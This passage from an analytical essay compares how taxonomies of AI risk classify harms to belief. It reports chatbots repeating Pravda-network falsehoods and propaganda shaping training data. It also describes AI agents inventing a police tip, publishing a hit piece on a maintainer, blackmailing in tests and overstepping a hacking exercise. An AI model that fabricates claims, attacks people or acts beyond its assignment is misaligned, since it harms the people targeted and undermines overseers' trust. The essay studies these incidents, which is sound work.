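It is harder to blame the developer for the loss of independent judgement. A model that is right 90% of the time may be working as intended, and the harm can occur without any user or developer behaving badly, so it is neither an accident nor misuse. A developer can't make a model much more accurate just by choosing to. It could instead withdraw the model, which would make the majority almost certain to be right again but reduce each copier's accuracy from 90% to 60%. However, former copiers would probably switch to the next-best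 model, from another company, and the group would again depend on one source of error.

The one-agent test therefore needs a rule about how others respond when the agent changes its behaviour. If everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, a dominant developer almost always counts as able to prevent the harm. If users and rivals can respond, the developer counts only when its change would still prevent the harm after they do. The second rule is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche example, where the slope would still be there if one hiker stayed at home. It also requires a forecast of how people would react, and analysts may disagree about that forecast.

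A developer might keep its users even if its chatbot showed the evidence on both sides or asked for their own view before answering. Those users would then regain some independence, and the developer would have had the power to reduce the harm all along. Under this rule, a harm can also stop being structural because somebody invents a remedy that one company can apply.

A lean that all models share is a better candidate for structural harm. In the example with three models that always err together, suppose one developer corrects its model completely. Its 200 users now vote correctly, but when the other two models are wrong, their 400 users still vote wrongly. Only about 441 of the 1,001 votes are then correct, so the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. No developer can fix the problem alone. The three companies' models also revised the student essays in a common direction. This is a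 real but milder example of the same problem, because an editor who switched from one company's model to another would still get revisions in that direction.

A lean that many models share may still have a single source. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models might resemble each other because their developers use similar data or train on text that other models produced, though they could not establish the cause. If one widely used dataset turned out to be responsible, its maintainer could correct the lean across models, which no developer can do, much as one Arizona election office might correct five chatbots by publishing a clearer page. If the cause is instead that every company trains for the approval of similar raters and customers, no single person or group could correct it. Users would experience the same thing in both cases, so an analyst would have to trace the lean to its source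 before deciding whether to call it structural.

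## Planted sources and AI agents that spread falsehoods unasked

When a chatbot repeats a falsehood from a source, both the source's author and the company behind the chatbot may be responsible. Similarly, when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) publishes a falsehood that nobody requested, the cause could be its operator, its developer or perhaps the agent itself.

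### The Pravda network

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a group of websites began republishing stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. Researchers call it the Pravda network, from the Russian word for "truth" in many of the sites' addresses. The sites publish almost no original material and attract few human readers, yet they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global "News" Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the ratings company NewsGuard (2025) argued that the intended audience is chatbots. Other researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming".

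NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had carried. It asked about each story neutrally, then in a way that assumed the story was true, and then as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of the 450 answers. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten treated the ban as real, although Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine.

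Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that the chatbots they tested mostly referred to Pravda sites when little else was available, a situation known as a data void. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, they collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to debunk it. These references clustered around narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered.

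The two rates measure different things. Two of NewsGuard's three kinds of question pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, so its 33% reflects a stress test more than ordinary use. Alyukov's team used only 13 questions, and a different 13 might have produced a noticeably different rate. A later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Talking Points* (2025), suggests how much the wording matters. Four chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions about the war, and in about a quarter of answers to questions that sought support for a pro-Russian claim. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, so these figures don't show how often the chatbots misled anyone.

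The articles' influence also depends on how they reach a model. If a developer collects them as training text, they can influence answers long afterwards and are hard to remove. If a chatbot finds them when it searches the web to answer a question, the deployer can end their influence by blocking the site. An answer that links to a Pravda page is evidence of a web search, but it doesn't show that the network has changed what any model learned.

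### Why the dispute is also about misuse and accident

The false answers sound like misuse if NewsGuard is right that the publishers deliberately caused them, but like an accident if Alyukov and colleagues are right that the chatbots failed to handle a shortage of good sources. The argument over percentages therefore affects which category applies, and whether to pursue the publishers or improve how the chatbots choose sources.

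But the two explanations are compatible. Suppose a chatbot's search tool gives it the five most relevant pages. A planted article on a well-covered subject has to compete with hundreds of reliable ones, but if the subject is a rumour that no serious newspaper has mentioned, all five pages may come from the network. Such data voids make seeding easy, and a publisher with millions of articles is well placed to fill them. The Harvard study is good evidence that volume alone can't shift answers on every subject, but it doesn't show that the publishers weren't trying.

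Their intentions are harder to establish than their output. NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, as saying that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The quote shows that pro-Russian propagandists had the idea of influencing AI, but it is weaker evidence of what the network intended, since Dougan is better known for running other fake news sites.

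Even a publisher with that aim fits the definition of misuse awkwardly. Misuse means causing harm by using an AI system, and someone who only puts up a web page hasn't used the chatbot, unless "using" a system includes feeding it material. Counting that as use seems reasonable when the publisher writes for chatbots, but the definition would be too broad if it covered every liar whose article a chatbot happened to find.

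The one-agent test gives different answers for different stories. If the Pravda sites closed, a chatbot might still find the same story on the Russian outlets the sites copied. A deployer could block the sites, though the network can open new ones. A fact-checker could fill the gap in coverage with a single article. For the Truth Social story, any one of these three steps might have been enough to prevent the harm. The test may therefore identify several agents who could have prevented the harm without showing which of them caused it.

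### State media in training data

Propaganda written only for people can still influence a model. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) found large amounts of text from the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department in open Chinese-language training collections. Commercial models had also memorised distinctive phrases from this propaganda at higher rates than phrases from other documents. Chinese newspapers often print the same official article, and a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

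To test whether state propaganda changes the opinions in a model's answers as well as the phrases it memorises, the researchers trained an open-weight model further on such propaganda. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. They also found that commercial models gave more favourable answers when asked in Chinese than in English. That difference could come from culture or from what Chinese speakers write, but the training experiment shows that propaganda can make answers more favourable. It doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from propaganda, because their developers don't publish the full training data.

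The Chinese state intended the text to influence newspaper readers, and much of it is older than the chatbots it now affects, so the state didn't misuse an AI system. For a developer that collected the text without wanting its slant, the result is an accident. Now that the research is public, a developer that does nothing is closer to knowingly accepting the slant. But removing every state newspaper from the training data would also remove a lot of accurate reporting in Chinese.

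Waight and colleagues warn that states now have more reason to produce propaganda with models in mind. If a ministry began doing so, it might publish the same articles as before. The case would then move from accident towards misuse because the ministry's plans had changed, even though the text, the model and the answers stayed the same.

Text can also change a model's behaviour when no propagandist is involved. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced blackmail by Claude to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If its account is right, the people who wrote those stories contributed to the problem unintentionally, and the developer corrected it without their help.

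### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An agent can also make up a falsehood instead of repeating one. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved killings. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. The model had seen nobody, and the page contained no description.

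Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting anything destructive. They didn't forbid submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank and sent the tip.

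The police found Claude's false tip in their records after Anthropic contacted them in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to police. The tip therefore did little or no epistemic harm, but a more plausible one might have sent detectives after a witness who didn't exist. Enough such tips would also make real ones harder to find, which would damage a source the police rely on.

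Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases of Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic attributes most of the wider set of incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That doesn't describe the tip very well, because no restriction was blocking Claude. Anthropic says that in this case Claude seems to have been producing example content, and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company says this view may change with further analysis.

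### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The second case targeted a person, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code, in response to a task labelled "good first issue". Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the proposal. The agent, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts.

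In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that volunteers had reserved this task to help newcomers learn. Shambaugh estimates, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. Some of those commenters may simply have disagreed with the policy.

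A second falsehood appeared when the technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed several invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them and took the article down. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents from collecting its text, so Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Unlike the attack, this error passed through a newsroom, where somebody could have checked the quotations against the blog.

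The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. They had set it up with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, to find and fix bugs in scientific programs and write a blog about its work. The operator called this a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator has an obvious interest in denying it, though Shambaugh finds the denial believable.

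The operator says they supervised the agent very little. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a copy of a later post by Shambaugh, quotes the operator's usual reply when the agent mentioned a comment on its code: "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent ran for another six days after the attack appeared, and the operator hasn't explained why.

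The agent also had a file of standing instructions, SOUL.md, that described its personality. The version the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". It contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. It also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", so the attack arguably followed some of the instructions and broke another.

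### Malfunction, own act or neglect

These cases could be described as malfunctions, in which the agents did their jobs badly. That description fits the false tip well. Claude was supposed to try out tasks on webpages and treated a murder inquiry like any other page, and nothing suggests that the false lead served any further purpose. The description is less convincing for the attack on Shambaugh, because a post that shames a maintainer is a recognisable way to get a rejected change accepted.

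That apparent purpose is the main reason to call the attack the agent's own act. Shambaugh calls it misaligned behaviour and describes it as an attempt to damage a reputation and force the code into the library. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The attack doesn't clearly meet that description, because nobody is known to have told the agent not to attack people on its blog, and its instructions encouraged it to push back. Some classifications separate misalignment from mistakes, and this case could fit either category.

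The evidence for neglect is easier to check because it concerns what people did. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh let it publish posts about real people without reading them first. Anthropic let a model perform made-up tasks on live websites without forbidding it to submit forms, and didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Either operator could have prevented the harm by requiring approval before the AI posted or sent anything, so both cases pass the one-agent test.

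Neglect doesn't rule out the other two explanations. A dog may bite both because its owner left the gate open and because it tends to bite. An AI agent may likewise have a disposition to spread falsehoods, meaning a stable tendency that shows without anyone asking for it in the conversation.

### Two tests for a disposition

One incident can't establish a disposition, because a model may give a rare answer once and hardly ever again. The first test is whether the behaviour recurs, ideally with different prompts and operators. Anthropic reported at least one other case besides the tip, which is some evidence that it does. In that case, according to Fortune, a model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website instead of stopping before submission. But both incidents happened at Anthropic, and the second may not have involved false information.

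There are better counts for another kind of overreach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs (21%) it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Even the lower figure is too high to dismiss as a fluke, but 43 runs of one exercise are weak evidence of how the model behaves in others.

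The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes incidents from a different operator, in which several Claude models attacked real systems during tests built by an outside partner. One model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. That doesn't explain the British tests, where the institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

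Detecting rare behaviour requires many more trials. If a model submits false tips at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *r* is roughly 3/*n*. A developer that reran the Philadelphia task 300 times without a false tip could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that visited 10,000 similar forms would submit about 100 false tips.

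The second test is whether the behaviour disappears when someone removes the instruction that may have caused it. The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues come close to this test. Gemini used manipulative cues much less often when it had only a hidden goal and no order to manipulate, but it still used some. The remaining cues may reflect a disposition or a response to the hidden goal, which the researchers left in place.

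Instructions can also encourage an action without naming it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. It sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when the system prompt told it to take initiative or act boldly, and it took somewhat less extreme actions under subtler prompts. Nobody had asked for the emails, but a deployer could probably reduce their number by removing the instruction to act boldly. An agent that sends such accusations on incomplete evidence could easily spread a falsehood about an innocent person.

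Anthropic also edited the transcript of one of the hacking incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging that real harm was more likely, so the mistaken belief that it was in a simulation wasn't the whole explanation. However, the model was still assigned to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives it such an assignment. The evidence supports a tendency to overstep during an assigned attack rather than a general tendency to attack.

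For the Shambaugh case, a researcher could run the agent through many rejected contributions with its full personality file, then with OpenClaw's default file, and then with no file. If the attacks stopped when the default file replaced the full one, the operator's additions would be the likely cause. If they stopped only when there was no file, the platform's default wording, which tells agents to have opinions and be resourceful, would be partly responsible. If they continued even with no file, that would point to the underlying model.

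An exact reconstruction may be impossible. The operator switched between models, and OpenClaw allows an agent to edit its own personality file, so the published file may include words the operator didn't write. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites. If so, the behaviour depends on the model or the setting, and attributing it to AI agents in general would be wrong.

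### What can be said without settling whether models have intentions

News reports often describe such agents as "going rogue", and Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, asks whether to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. The phrase suggests that the agent made a decision, which nobody has shown, and it draws attention away from the operator. Avoiding all talk of goals would also have a drawback, because describing an agent's goals is often the simplest way to predict what it will do next.

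A researcher can study goals in this limited sense without deciding whether a model has intentions as people do. If MJ Rathbun was trying to get its code accepted, it should attack less often when an attack can't help, for instance after the project has closed for good. If it was imitating the indignant blog posts of rejected programmers, it should attack about as often whether or not an attack could help. The same method could test Anthropic's claim that Claude's tip was only example content. If the claim is right, Claude should invent details as readily on a form about a lost umbrella as on one about a murder.

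We can apply the accident category without either result, because it depends on what the makers and operators intended. The tip was an accident, because Anthropic didn't want false information sent to the police. The attack on Shambaugh was also an accident if the operator's account is true, and misuse if the operator secretly ordered it. The agent's further six days of operation are harder to call an accident, since by then the operator knew what it had done and could have switched it off. These classifications would hold even if the agent was shown to have meant what it wrote, although "accident" would then be an odd name for what it did.

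Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference who directed the attack, because harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace in either case. This is true of the danger to future targets. But a commenter under Shambaugh's post objected that blurring the distinction lets people pass off deliberate misconduct as a machine's innocent error. The objection is strong here because the only direct account of the instructions comes from the anonymous operator. Some laws already bar defendants from blaming an autonomous AI in court, but a court can't apply them to the operator until the operator is identified.

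## How other classifications divide the same harms

Whether the attack on Shambaugh counts as an accident or misuse depends on an anonymous operator's account, and a company that knowingly leaves a slant in its chatbot fits neither category. Some other classifications of AI risk have a category for cases like these. Comparing them helps show which problems come from the choice of categories and which come from the harms themselves.

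### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which appear to be misuse, accident and structural risk under new names. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as fabricated information and misleading advice, and scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy.

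Systemic risk depends on how widely people use AI and, unlike structural risk, can include harms that a single agent could prevent. If a dominant chatbot misstates a law, for example, the error could count as systemic but not structural, because the developer could correct it alone. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" instead refers to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

Bengio and colleagues discuss influence and manipulation under malicious use, but they first note that some of these harms, such as dependence on AI, occur unintentionally. They then cover companion apps optimised for engagement, sponsored content in chatbot conversations, and sycophancy, none of which requires a malicious actor. They also warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, which would be a fault in development. They discuss sycophancy again under systemic risks,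 when describing how AI affects the information people use to make decisions.

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which a slanted writing assistant shifted people's views about social media, also appears twice. It is listed under malicious use in a table of studies measuring how well models can manipulate people, and cited under systemic risks as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Because a slant can also arise by accident, the experiment is relevant to all three kinds of risk.

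Filing it twice is reasonable in a review of evidence, because an experiment on how people respond to a slanted assistant is relevant regardless of what caused the slant. But a regulator who used the chapter title to choose remedies would concentrate on propagandists and fraudsters, and might overlook how developers train their models.

A chatbot's ordinary political lean is harder to place in this scheme. The 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition left it out to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The closest match is now the discussion of biased information environments, under systemic risks, even if the lean comes from one model whose developer could correct it.

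### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems. In these cases, changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

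The definition of structural risk is close to the one-agent test, possibly because Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and the 2019 essay. The main change is that the scheme divides accidents by what the system knew. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. A model that gives its human overseers a convincing answer it knows to be wrong is misaligned.

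Mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to prevent most serious mistakes. For misalignment, they also propose treating the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring.

The distinction depends heavily on what it means for a model to know something. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to cover an "instinctive" bias a model has learned and even a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" a harmful action is good. A model that flatters users because raters rewarded flattery would therefore be misaligned if its developer wanted honesty. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for Election Day has probably made a mistake. But if a chatbot leaves out the employers' side of a strike, an investigator could not tell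 from the answer whether it had learned to favour strikers or had simply been trained on little text about the employers.

Several information harms fit none of the four areas. If the bookshop trains its own model to push sponsored books without telling customers, none of the four applies, because the shop is the developer, intends the model to do this and could stop it. If the shop rents a model instead, the same sales pitch is misuse if the developer's terms of service forbid hidden persuasion and the shop counts as a user.

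Planted sources are hard to classify for a different reason. When a chatbot repeats a false story that a propagandist planted, treating the harm only as the chatbot's mistake leaves out the propagandist, who is not a user in the ordinary sense.

Slow harms also fit poorly. A chatbot that unknowingly nudges someone's opinions over hundreds of conversations does not cause harm through a short sequence of outputs. An analyst could classify the nudging as misalignment by calling it a learned bias, but only under the broad meaning of "know".

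These gaps matter less for the scheme's own purpose. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and they group risks by what a developer can do about them. They say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. The four areas help a laboratory divide up its safety work, but anyone using them to count harms to belief would miss some cases and count others twice.

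### How 74 documents describe the causes

Another way to test a classification is to see whether people who list AI risks agree about what causes them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and coded most of them in two ways. One set of codes describes the kind of harm, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. The other describes its cause through three questions:

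- Who or what caused the risk? The answer is a human, an AI system or "other".
- Was it intentional? The answer is intentional, unintentional or "other".
- When did it arise? The answer is before deployment, after deployment or "other".

"Intentional" has an unusual meaning here. It covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even an unwanted one. A company that knowingly releases a slanted chatbot could therefore count as acting intentionally, although it would prefer one without the slant.

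Three of the subdomains are especially relevant to knowledge and belief. The percentages show how the researchers coded the risks in each one.

| Subdomain | Caused by a human | Caused by AI | Other cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 9% | 58% | 32% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 23% | 36% | 41% | 5% | 36% | 59% |
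| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 72% | 11% | 17% | 89% | 0% | 11% |

Humans intentionally cause the risk in 68% of the disinformation entries, which fits the usual idea of misuse. AI unintentionally causes it in 55% of the false information entries, which fits the usual idea of an accident. For pollution of the information ecosystem, the most common combination, at 41%, is "other" for both cause and intent. Timing varies less, with 75% to 90% of the risks in each subdomain arising after deployment.

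The lists mostly agree about lies and errors but not about the gradual decline of shared sources. This decline also appears less often, in 16% of the documents, compared with 51% for disinformation and influence at scale.

Some of the agreement comes from how Slattery and colleagues defined the subdomains. False information covers systems that "inadvertently" generate or spread it, while disinformation requires an aim to manipulate people. A risk therefore needs roughly the right intent to be placed in either subdomain. The definition of information pollution doesn't mention intent, so the figures for that subdomain are a better guide to the documents themselves.

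That subdomain also appears to contain only 22 risks, since all of its percentages match fractions of 22. Recoding one risk would therefore move a figure by nearly five percentage points. The documents are not fully independent either. Three are related papers with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger, and Slattery and colleagues used one of these as the starting point for their own domains.

"Other" is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that people and AI caused the harm together, that the document was ambiguous, or that the document did not address the question. The 59% figure for "other" intent in information pollution may therefore reflect vague writing more than disagreement, which would require some documents to attribute the harm to malicious people and others to careless ones.

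A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and followed the source document's description instead of investigating the cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation could fit under either misinformation or malicious use, but they had to choose one domain for each risk. The percentages therefore reflect how the source documents describe risks and how the coders classified those that fit more than one domain.

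The figures also don't measure whether two people would classify the same harm the same way. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested this, and recommend that future work do so with coders from outside their team. Such a test would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders used the labels for cause as often as the table shows, but assigned them at random. For false information, they would agree 0.04² + 0.87² + 0.09² = 76.7% of the time, because 87% of the labels are "AI". For information pollution, they would agree only 0.23² + 0.36² + 0.41² = 35.1% of the time.

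Statisticians usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the coders agreed on 80% of cases in both subdomains, kappa would be about 0.14 for false information, which is little better than chance, and 0.69 for information pollution, which is quite good.

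### A decision tree about what the creators expected

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by who is accountable and what they expected. Their scheme is a decision tree for harms that AI causes on the scale of a whole society:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from a diffusion of responsibility.
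2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, its impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, its impact was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
5. Are they mainly state actors? If not, the harm is criminal weaponisation. If so, it is state weaponisation.

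Critch and Russell adapted the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. Each question in the tree has only two answers, so every harm that enters the tree gets exactly one label. They admit that a complete classification isn't necessarily useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be just as complete.

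Most of these categories depend on the creators' intentions, and the first question identifies cases in which the creators have no shared intention. Critch and Russell fault an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that creators always have one. Slattery and colleagues based their causal codes on that taxonomy but added "other" for cases without a clear cause or intent.

Wilful indifference is the most useful addition for information harms. It covers creators who pursue profit or influence and knowingly allow harm as a side effect. Critch and Russell list misinformation among such harms, alongside pollution and mental illness. In their fictional example, a company's automated testing shows that the company can gain users by making them create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy.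 An outside audit is inconclusive because the system is too opaque.

Wilful indifference also describes the company that knowingly left a slant in its chatbot. But because of a loophole in the third question, the harm counts as merely worse than expected if the company sincerely thinks the slant poses no substantial risk to society.

The tree also separates a known slant from a fault like the sycophancy in GPT-4o. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, an email assistant learns from whether users send the replies it suggests. Users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about offending people, so it gradually makes a large part of the population more anxious and distrustful. The company neither wanted nor foresaw this, so the story belongs in the category of impacts that were worse than expected. OpenAI's update fits the same category, at least until the company had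 clear evidence of the fault.

A category like wilful indifference can easily disappear when someone sorts risks by topic, as the repository shows. Slattery and colleagues placed none of the risks they took from Critch and Russell under misinformation. In their discussion of competition between AI developers, they quote the list of side effects that includes misinformation.

### One maker and many copies

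One of Critch and Russell's stories resembles the example of voters who copy the same model. A chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a six-month trial, and its makers release a free version that works without an internet connection. Over half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. It often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors". Few would act on this advice by themselves, but when whole groups of friends get it, they take it more seriously, and many leave their jobs or colleges together.

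Critch and Russell classify this impact as "bigger than expected" because a single team made the chatbot. The one-agent test can give a different answer. The team could have prevented the harm before the release, but afterwards people had copies that ran offline. The team could no longer withdraw the chatbot, and no single user could have made much difference by deleting a copy, so the harm then looks structural. The two methods can give different results when a tool has one maker and millions of copies, because the tree's first question is about who made the technology and the one-agent test is about who could still prevent the harm.

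For cases like this, Critch and Russell suggest that AI systems should become more cautious as more copies of them are running. A chatbot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunchtime walk, but if a million copies each sent someone there, the park would be badly overcrowded. An advice chatbot could likewise avoid recommending the same drastic step to a whole group of friends, though it would need to know whom the other copies were advising.

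The tree's focus on creators is a bigger problem for ordinary misuse. Critch and Russell's examples of criminal weaponisation include someone who modifies delivery-drone software so that the drones can carry explosives. The software's creators intended no harm, so the tree, read literally, would not place this case in that category. An analyst could treat the person who modified the software as the creator of a new system. That approach fits the New Hampshire robocalls poorly, because a political consultant who commissions a fake recording has not created an AI technology in any ordinary sense.

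### Four cases in five schemes

The table uses each scheme's published definitions to classify four cases from earlier sections: a shop's undisclosed persuasion, a slant that a company knows about and leaves in place, falsehoods planted for chatbots to find, and the loss of independent judgement when many people rely on similar models. The placements are interpretations. The decision tree applies only if the harm is widespread enough.

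| Scheme | Undisclosed persuasion | Known slant | Planted sources | Loss of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, accident, structural risk | Misuse | No clear category | Misuse by the publisher, accident for the chatbot company | Structural |
| Malicious use, malfunction, systemic risk | Malicious use | Systemic risk or malfunction | Malicious use or malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Misuse, misalignment, mistake, structural risk | Misuse if the developer forbids it, otherwise no clear category | Misalignment | Mistake by the chatbot, no place for the publisher | Structural |
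| Cause and intent | Human, intentional | Human or AI, arguably intentional | Human and intentional, or AI and unintentional | Other, unintentional |
| Decision tree about creators | Wilful indifference if the shop foresees substantial harm | Wilful indifference if the company foresees substantial harm | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference after a warning | Diffusion of responsibility, or bigger or worse than expected if there is one developer |

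The five schemes are most consistent on the loss of independence, although the decision tree gives a different answer when one developer is dominant. They are least consistent on undisclosed persuasion. For the same sales pitch, the shop is malicious, indifferent or absent, depending on the scheme. The schemes differ because each is based on a different party's wishes. An analyst who starts from the customer's interests sees an abuse, while one who starts from the developer's intent may see a product working as designed.

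The known slant shows most clearly what a new category can add. The label "misalignment" describes the model's behaviour but leaves out the company's knowledge of the slant, which "wilful indifference" includes. The cause-and-intent codes also allow for that knowledge because they define "intentional" broadly, but a company that wanted the slant would get the same code as one that merely tolerated it.

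Planted sources remain hard to classify in every scheme, however detailed its categories, because two parties contribute to one harm in different ways and a single label can describe only one contribution.

### Precision and its price

The repository gives a rough idea of how many risks count as misuse or accident. Of the risks coded for cause, about 23% are harms that people cause intentionally, and about 20% are harms that AI causes unintentionally. Counting harms that people cause unintentionally as accidents would add another 9%, for a total of about 52%. Most of the remaining risks lack a clear cause, a clear intent or both. In about 8% of all the coded risks, AI causes harm intentionally, which is roughly the group that Shah and colleagues call misalignment. These percentages are shares of entries in published lists, so they do not measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

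More precise schemes can describe more of the harms that the three categories leave out, but they require facts that outsiders rarely have. Classifying the New Hampshire robocalls as misuse requires knowing what the consultant wanted, which the calls themselves made fairly obvious. Separating a mistake from misalignment requires knowing what the model had learned. Separating an impact that was worse than expected from wilful indifference requires knowing what a company foresaw, which may be recorded only in internal messages.

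Every extra question also gives analysts another chance to disagree. Suppose two analysts agree on any one question 90% of the time and their disagreements are independent. The original scheme needs about two questions: whether one agent could have prevented the harm, and whether anyone intended it. The analysts would agree on both 0.9² = 81% of the time. Classifying a harm as wilful indifference takes four questions, and they would agree on all four 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. The real gap could be larger, since it is often harder to find out what a company expected than what it did.

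The extra work is worthwhile when it leads to a different remedy. It does for wilful indifference, because a company that already knows about a slant does not need another bug report. Critch and Russell recommend industry standards, outside audits and continual checks on how products affect people, all of which put pressure on a company that would rather not act. Separating misalignment from mistakes helps engineers choose safeguards, but it is less useful to an election official who wants a wrong date corrected. The remedy for a planted article depends on whether it reached the model in training or in a later web search.

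A modest compromise would keep the three categories and add a fourth for harm that a company knows about, could reasonably prevent and leaves in place. Anyone classifying a harm would have to ask one more question, and the known slant would have its own category. Planted sources would instead need a separate entry for each party. The publisher's entry could record a deliberate falsehood, and the chatbot company's entry could record an accident until someone warned the company and a tolerated fault after that.

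## What each category implies about blame

A record that a chatbot company "tolerated a fault" reads like a verdict, even if its writer only meant to classify the harm. The three older labels also affect whom people blame. If people hear that a harm was misuse, they will look for a guilty user. If they hear it was an accident, they will look for a careless engineer, and if it was structural, they may not look for anyone.

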